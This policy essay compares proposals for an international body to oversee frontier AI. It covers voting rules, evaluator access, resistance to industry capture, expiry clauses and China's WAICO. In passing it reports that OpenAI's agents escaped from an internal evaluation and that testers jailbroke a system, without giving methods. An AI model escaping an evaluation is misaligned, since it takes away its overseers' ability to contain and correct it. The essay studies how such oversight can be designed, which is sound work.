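Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a treaty that would permit frontier development on conditions. National AI safety institutes would set a computation threshold and test every model above it, both during and after training. They would have partial (grey-box) or full (white-box) access to a model's inner workings. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management.

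These are strong powers, but Scholefield and colleagues did not explain how the institutes would reach a joint decision. They also did not provide for a head, a budget or withdrawal. The missing voting rule matters most, since the institutes will not always agree.

The home state might then settle the matter alone. The paper acknowledges that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, and that the other institutes would have to accept the results. The American centre, for example, would judge American models. A minister can also give a national institute new tasks without amending any treaty, as Lutnick did with the American centre in 2025.

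### A ban governed by Washington and Beijing

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies catastrophic risks from AI. It contains fifteen articles with commentary. Superintelligence here means AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would halt frontier development rather than supervise it.

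An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and its members would pay the whole regular budget. Inspectors from both countries would have to consent in writing at the site before any training run that needed approval. The agreement's technical staff could examine the code and data and ask for copies of the model during training.

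Neither of the two main home states could loosen the rules alone, which is a real protection. But amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, without a vote by the other parties, so the two states could release each other from the rules. Challenge inspections would also require consensus, so either state could veto an inspection of its own sites. At the OPCW, no single state can block a challenge inspection.

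Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a state could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and if it then tried to build superintelligence, it could face sabotage or military attack. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to hand over its data centres. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty and mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

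The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version in which control is shared more broadly. Its Article III creates a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. A majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or recall the body's head. Every party contributes to the budget, on a scale based on the UN's.

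Washington and Beijing would find this much harder to accept, since other states could outvote them. The article also does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of the council or of those voting. Recalling the head could therefore take ten votes, or only seven if just the ten members needed for a quorum vote. Bustani lost his post at the OPCW because of a similar difference.

| | Belfield's agency | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
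|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set and monitor standards, spread benefits | Test models above a threshold, pause dangerous ones | Prevent superintelligence |
| Voting | Not specified | Not specified | Consensus of the United States and China |
| Head | Not specified | Not specified | Council appoints for four years, renewable once, and may recall |
| Funding | Not specified | Not specified | Council members |
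| Access to models | Document checks, then remote monitoring, then audits | Partial or full view of inner workings | Code, data and copies during training |
| Withdrawal | Not specified, but non-compliant states lose chip imports | Not specified | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |

### A body of forty states

Suppose 40 states create a body whose central rule is that independent evaluators must test every frontier model before release. Changing the mandate takes two-thirds of all members, or 27 votes, so any 14 states can block a change. Replacing the head takes a simple majority, or 21 votes. A home state can order its developers to withhold their models from the evaluators without any vote.

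| Action | Rule | Votes needed | States that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mandate | Two-thirds of all members | 27 | 14 |
| | Three-quarters of all members | 30 | 11 |
| | Two-thirds of votes cast, with ten abstentions | 20 | 11 |
| | Consensus of all members | 40 | 1 |
| | Consensus of a two-state council | 2 | 1, if on the council |
| Replace the head | Simple majority of all members | 21 | 20 |
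| | Two-thirds of all members | 27 | 14 |
| Withhold models | Any voting rule | 0 | None |

The OPCW's votes showed that a higher voting threshold blocks improvements as well as attempts to weaken safety commitments. With a three-quarters rule, 11 states friendly to developers could stop the body from adding a test for an unforeseen danger.

A director-general's dismissal and reappointment need different rules. Requiring a two-thirds vote for dismissal lets 14 loyal states keep a director-general in office mid-term, but requiring it for reappointment too would let 14 hostile states refuse a second term. A single long term would avoid the reappointment vote, though members would be stuck with a poor choice for longer.

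A home state needs no allies to withhold a model, and no voting rule can change that. The founding treaty could make withholding a model a breach, but as the Iranian case shows, finding a breach does not get inspectors in. The members can, however, make it easier to respond. If a penalty needs 27 votes, the home state can block it with 13 allies. If the penalty applies automatically and lifting it takes 27 votes, the home state needs 26 allies to lift it.

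An automatic penalty would also spare governments the kind of public vote that exposed them to American threats at the IMO. But they would still have to enforce the penalty, for example by closing their markets to untested models, and Washington could threaten them then. Early access offers some further protection, because evaluators who work with a model throughout its training will learn something about it before a government orders them out. They would still know nothing about the next model.

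### The tobacco rule

Voting rules also do little to stop a developer from lobbying delegates or offering jobs to secretariat staff. The best-known treaty rule against such influence is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005. It requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry".

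Guidelines the parties adopted in 2008 start from the premise that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. Under these guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies openly and only when regulation strictly requires it. Governments should also refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, prevent conflicts of interest among officials, and treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

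The rule has had some effect. In 2010 the Philippines barred public officials from unnecessary contact with the industry. But a 2003 law had given the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco regulation, and the 2010 rule left that seat in place. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that governments had only partly applied the guidelines.

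The tobacco industry also found ways around health ministries. In 2017 a Reuters investigation based on internal documents showed that Philip Morris International was trying to influence the convention's meetings through national delegations and wanted more delegates from outside the health field. China's delegations have included officials of its tobacco monopoly. Article 5.3 has given health officials good grounds for turning companies away, but it cannot stop a government from representing its own industry. A frontier AI body would have the same problem with the governments of countries where AI companies are based.

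Such a body could not adopt the tobacco guidelines in full. A health ministry can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them without the manufacturer's help, but AI evaluators need developers to give them models that are not yet on sale, often with the safeguards switched off, and access to engineers who can explain how the models work. Britain's institute gets its models through voluntary agreements, which the tobacco guidelines tell governments to refuse. The conflict of interest is also not quite as deep as it is with tobacco, because no cigarette is safe, whereas a developer can make money from a model that has passed its safety tests.

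The body would also have difficulty hiring experts who are independent of AI companies. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the leading companies at around 5,000. A body that refused to hire any of them would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models. Belfield notes that AI companies pay staff largely in shares, so recruits from these companies might own shares in a company they were supposed to test. The body could require them to sell those shares and to wait before returning to a developer.

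Other parts of the tobacco rule would transfer more easily. The body could publish its meetings with developers, refuse their money and keep their employees out of national delegations. Developers would supply models and technical advice but have no part in deciding whether a model had passed.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Contracts developers signed with outside evaluators in late 2026 show how much access is possible without a treaty. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

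OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI gave access to more organisations than Anthropic did on its own best terms, but "confidential" could cover much more than a narrow redaction. How much each company actually removes will matter more than the wording of its terms.

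METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was published on 5 November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since a public account of how to accelerate AI research could make the world less safe. But outsiders must now take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

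Withholding material can also hide weaknesses. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR was free to say so publicly. That right is important because an evaluator that could publish only what the developer approved would be of little use to anyone else.

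An international body could improve on these contracts by separating what evaluators tell the secretariat from what gets published. Evaluators would send their full findings to a small staff with security clearances, and the developer could ask for redactions only in the public version. Someone other than the developer would rule on disputed redactions, and any delay would have a time limit. Developers would worry about leaks, especially if the staff came from rival home states. Scher and colleagues propose passing everything the technical staff learn to both the US and Chinese governments, which would reassure those governments but probably alarm every company.

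### The risk of locking in mistakes

Rules that are hard to weaken are also hard to correct, and the founders of an AI body would probably get some of them wrong. Scholefield and colleagues found computation thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in earlier treaty proposals, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed threshold would also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, so it might fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring a growing number of harmless models above it.

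Tests can become outdated just as quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first test as proof of safety would have approved the system.

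Strict rules also have drawbacks, including delayed medical and economic benefits. Governments whose participation the norm depends on may also leave the agreement if they cannot correct a rule they consider mistaken. Finke therefore argues that states need a plausible way out, and that an agreement should specify when its limits can be relaxed. None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties that Finke examined defines conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved.

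Finke proposes a five-year term for an agreement that caps training computation. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time a frontier data centre has taken to build. The short notice period would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

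An expiry date, however, makes a rule easier to end. In the body of 40 states, 14 members can block the repeal of a permanent rule. If the rule lapses unless two-thirds renew it, 14 members can end it by refusing to renew. Finke acknowledges that developers could prepare for the expiry date and that interested parties could focus their lobbying on it. An expiry date may suit a temporary cap, but it would be a poor way to protect a lasting duty to test models.

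A better design makes the central norm hard to change and puts the technical details in an annex that members can revise more easily. In a similar proposal by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change thresholds at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The parties would also review the whole agreement every three years.

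The Chemical Weapons Convention already separates amendments from technical changes. In November 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals without reopening the ban. This change, the first to the list since the treaty took effect, came twenty months after attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Frontier AI would need faster revisions. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who would reconsider computation thresholds every couple of months.

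Technical revisions can also make a norm ineffective without repealing it. If a committee raised the testing threshold a hundredfold, the treaty would still require testing, but the requirement might not apply to any existing model. One safeguard is to make tightening easier than loosening, for instance by requiring 21 of the 40 votes to lower the threshold and 27 to raise it. To stop excessive caution from becoming permanent, each tightening could expire after two years unless 21 states confirmed it. The original threshold would not expire, so opponents could not remove the rule by waiting.

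Even the central norm, "test before release", could be mistaken, because a model can be dangerous before customers get it. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped from an evaluation inside the company. A duty to test before a model can cause serious harm would cover that case, though compliance would be harder to verify. The treaty could state this broader duty, and the annex could list when testing must happen, such as before wide internal use and again before release.

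The objection is therefore strong against fixed numbers and named tests, which should be easy to revise. It is much weaker against a duty to admit independent evaluators, because their findings are the best way to learn that a threshold is too strict or a test is too easy.

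## Pressure from autocracies compared with pressure from AI states and developers

Autocracies, powerful democracies and companies have all pressured the bodies in this table, which counts the regional organisations as one case. The written norms mostly survived, but practice varied much more.

| Case | Who applied pressure | Means | Protection | Commitment in words | Commitment in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
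| Regional organisations | Autocratic members | Growing weight among the members | Liberal mandates, heads and neighbours, of varying strength | Held up overall until 2019 | Hard to tell from annual reports |
| IAEA | United States, later Iran | Opposition to the head's third term; refusal of access | Binding safeguards agreements, an independent head, a majority on the Board | Intact | Inspectors in Iran reach only one nuclear power plant |
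| OPCW | United States, later Russia and Syria | Threat to withhold dues and a dismissal vote; a Security Council veto and refusal of access | Binding treaty and majority voting, but a head whom members could remove | Extended in 2018 to naming attackers | Findings against Syria, little effect on Russia |
| IMO | United States and Saudi Arabia | Threats of tariffs and visa bans; a motion to adjourn | Clear mandate, European support, a cautious head | Net-zero target kept | No binding rule |
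| Seabed Authority | The Metals Company and the United States | Licensing under American law | Exclusive mandate, an outspoken head, 46 states in favour of a pause | Reaffirmed in July 2026 | No commercial mining yet, but an American permit is pending |
| AI safety institutes | United States | Request that developers withhold models | No treaty or common head; a British minister lobbied | Network dropped "safety" from its name | Britain missed one model before Washington relented |

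Norms broke down in practice where a government controlled something they depended on. Iran controls the tunnels at Isfahan, and the United States controls access to its own market and has legal power over its developers' exports. Other members could outvote either government but could not take over what it controlled.

Whether the government applying pressure was democratic mattered surprisingly little. Autocracies relied mostly on votes, vetoes and closed sites, while the United States could also punish other members from outside the body, because they needed its money or its market.

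The United States applied pressure in five of the six cases and autocracies in four. These totals don't show which is the greater danger, because open disputes leave records, while an autocracy that quietly gets a friendly official into a secretariat may leave no record.

### The argument that autocracies are the chief danger

Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument. According to Semafor, he wrote in January 2026 that autocratic states might use powerful AI for repression and that democracies must outpace them.

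Amodei starts from the premise that advanced AI gives its owner so much power that an autocracy in the lead would endanger everyone else. He also thinks autocracies will keep building it whatever democracies do, and wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he gave this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also thinks an autocracy's promise to slow down would be hard to verify.

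Amodei concludes from these premises that developers should admit outside evaluators, that democracies should agree on common standards and limits, and that they should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". These steps need not come strictly in that order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in the meantime he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and better protect American models against theft.

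This argument is about who builds AI. It shows that autocracies are also the chief danger to an international body only if we assume they would use their membership to weaken its norms. Lenz and Schmidtke's work on regional organisations supports that assumption, as does the decline in votes to condemn violations at the UN Human Rights Council.

Autocracies can also spoil a norm by widening it. The UN Convention against Cybercrime was meant to help states investigate computer crime and share electronic evidence. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals to extend it before states have tried it out. China proposes making it a crime to use AI to spread false information intentionally. Russia's draft covers extremism and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. A government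 could use such provisions against its critics. If a frontier AI body had a loosely worded safety mandate, the mandate could be widened in the same way, and the body might still report every new restriction on speech as progress on safety.

Amodei's first premise is the weakest. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead could be in one capability or many, and could last weeks or years. A slightly better model would not by itself outweigh factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

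The remedy is open to question as well. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race as a game between two players. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The game has four possible outcomes:

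- **Safe Harmony:** both players pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Amodei's export controls are a response to Subversion. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would be worse than it had assumed, not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, showing Beijing the evidence from AI incidents would do more for an agreement than withholding chips. Export controls might still serve the separate aim of keeping the United States ahead while it slowed down.

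### The argument that home states and developers are the chief danger

In Bridgetown, Guterres said that power used to shift among countries but was now moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He said that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for this. He also said that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into a weapon (dpa-AFX).

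Home states and developers are the chief danger to a safety norm only if they also have a motive to weaken it. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, sees a motive in the fortunes that technology companies have made under light regulation. The official cites the 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, which governments agreed at the OECD in 2021 and which unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States. The companies also have a good deal of influence over the discussion. Apart from member states' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry when the Security Council debated AI in September.

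The remaining premise is that nobody else can compel them. Judit Bayer, a scholar of media law, compares large technology companies to medieval lords because they own infrastructure, computing power and data that governments need. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) considers their lobbying strong enough to amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and calls developers' voluntary commitments the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

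Guterres's account fits Barbados or Finland better than the United States. The US government showed in June that it could force Anthropic to take two models out of service within days. Most governments have lost power over AI to American officials as well as to American companies. A body that guarded only against corporate lobbying would still be exposed to pressure from the US government.

A vote on military AI gives some support to the view that a government's stake in a technology matters more than its political system. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it alongside Russia, Belarus and North Korea, as allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* reported. The negotiations would take place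 in a forum that decides by consensus, so opponents such as the United States and Russia could block an agreement.

Critics of the developers disagree about what to do. Bayer would give companies a formal place in an international body, where other members could at least see their lobbying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning that race.

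### Washington's case and the White House accord

The US government shares Amodei's belief that leadership in AI is decisive, but treats it as a reason to reject global rules. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said on 29 September, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had given the Security Council another reason: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand."

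Kratsios has a point, since few governments employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. But Britain does, and Washington had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers as well. Trump's premise is also a poor basis for trusting companies, because if second place is worthless, a developer has a strong reason to cut a test short.

What Washington offered in place of global rules was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to set up four layers of control:

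1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

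The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards, and the accord leaves open whether Congress or regulators will later make the measures compulsory. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

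These commitments are substantive and more specific than anything in the Finnish-Norwegian statement about how a company should organise its own oversight. But other governments have no role, and the auditor reports to the company's board, so a developer could receive an alarming audit and still release the model without breaking any law.

The administration does support some government testing. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. In August it showed companies a draft framework for vetting models before release. Participation is voluntary, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Secrecy may stop attackers from learning what the tests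 cover, but it also prevents allies from judging how demanding the tests are.

### What developers say and what they draft

Developers have backed stricter oversight than Washington has. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September plan, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

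Anthropic's lobbying looked less ambitious. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

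That reply addressed the state laws but not the court test, which matters more for safety. A regulator could seldom prove that a catastrophe was imminent before anyone had used the model. There is a case for involving a judge, because a government could abuse a power to block models, and a sudden order had affected Anthropic in June. But a judge could review the government's decision without requiring that much proof.

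In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development more generally. The contrast between the essay and the bill doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may draft a weak bill because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger. But the bill is better evidence than the essay of how a developer behaves when officials are about to write the rules. An international body should expect the same developer to bargain privately over the definitions while publicly calling for oversight.

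### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. They include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. No G7 or EU country was an original signatory (The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*).

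The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. WAICO has already held its first meeting, in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Iran also demanded affordable access to models and computing power for all countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

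According to an analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, one of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI risks jointly and promote safe, secure and ethical AI. The others concern access, cooperation and an open environment for development. WAICO's functions, which cover only civilian AI, include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people and aligning technical standards. They do not include testing frontier models or inspecting developers.

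WAICO's Council, made up of all members, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could take a decision. China would have one vote, but its economy is larger than those of all the other members combined, so autocratic power in WAICO would be very high by Lenz and Schmidtke's measure. The agreement also lets WAICO accept money from corporations if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, which is almost the opposite of the approach to industry in the tobacco convention's guidelines.

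WAICO could strengthen the wider support for safety norms. It gives dozens of countries without frontier developers a forum whose founding text includes "safe" AI, and China would find it awkward to disown a standard that its own organisation had adopted. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed it in Shanghai as a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. Joining has not forced governments to choose sides. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and it signed the Finnish-Norwegian statement, as did South Africa and Kazakhstan.

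It could also weaken that support by giving developers and governments an alternative. If WAICO adopted easier tests, a country could buy a model that had passed them and say the model met an international standard. SESEC asks whether members will end up using Chinese-led standards. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might have more influence in UN discussions than its members would separately. That influence would help a strict standard as much as a lax one.

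For now WAICO has only a declaratory commitment to safety, so it offers little protection to a norm of independent testing. Its technical standards are most worth watching, because if they used the same test methods as the network of institutes, a developer would gain little by switching from one body to the other.

### Whether safety norms differ from liberal norms

Most research on autocracies in international organisations concerns democracy, human rights and the rule of law. A duty to test AI models threatens autocrats much less than free elections do, and an AI system that escaped human control could threaten them as much as anyone else. Autocratic members of regional organisations seemed to resist some liberal norms more than others, so they might accept a safety norm they saw as useful to themselves.

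Bayer proposes a treaty organisation based on this shared interest. It would start with preventing global catastrophe, which she calls level zero, and its treaty would leave out constitutional and human rights values. The organisation would watch for dangerous developments, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. Bayer argues that bodies cooperate better when they avoid debates about values, citing the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, reaches a similar conclusion from 714 documents of the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperation in specific fields over agreement on broad principles.

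A safety norm that leaves out liberal values would be easier to adopt, but not necessarily easier to keep. A developer that skips a test may release its model months earlier, which also benefits its home state, whereas a government gains no lead over its rivals by jailing journalists. Democracies therefore have a motive to break safety norms, but mostly lack one to break liberal norms.

Outsiders also have more trouble telling whether anyone has broken a safety norm. Exiles, reporters and prisoners' families can often show that a government tortures people, whereas the best evidence about a model is inside the company that built it. The New Indian Express compares this to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where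 an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

An autocracy could therefore sincerely want every frontier model tested and still refuse to admit foreign testers, because it fears espionage or is used to secrecy. Evaluators embedded in a developer could solve this problem if the developer accepts them, but a Chinese developer would need Beijing's permission to accept them. The United States has already shown a milder form of this reluctance.

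### China as both autocracy and home state

China is both an autocracy and an AI state, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. If Beijing refused to admit international evaluators, observers could not tell from the refusal whether the cause was its political system or a wish to protect Chinese developers. Its criticism of Amodei's plan is similarly ambiguous, because a democracy facing the same export controls might well have objected too. Alberto reports that Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and quotes Global Times describing it as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance.

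China seems willing to cooperate on measures that don't require anyone to enter a laboratory. In November Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems. In September he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a planned system for reporting AI incidents to each other, but it was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials relied on direct contact instead.

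Governments that are either autocracies or home states of frontier developers, but not both, are more informative. The United States is a democracy and a home state, and it rejects a global body. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies without leading frontier developers, and all three signed the call to explore one. So far, the division over a frontier AI body follows the location of the developers more closely than the type of government. This evidence is weak because signing a statement is easy and none of the three has had to admit an inspector. Britain and France were also missing from the first list of signatories, though neither is a leading home state.

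The blocs now forming also mix democracies and autocracies. The ten countries that signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, while Brazil and South Africa joined WAICO. Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate first would have to compete with alliances that governments have built around chips, energy and investment.

A frontier AI body would need rules that bind both home states, the United States and China, even when their interests coincide. The former OECD official in IPS Journal points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of each country by consensus minus one, so no single government can block a critical report. In a frontier AI body, that rule would stop either state from vetoing a finding alone, but it would fail if each voted to protect the other.
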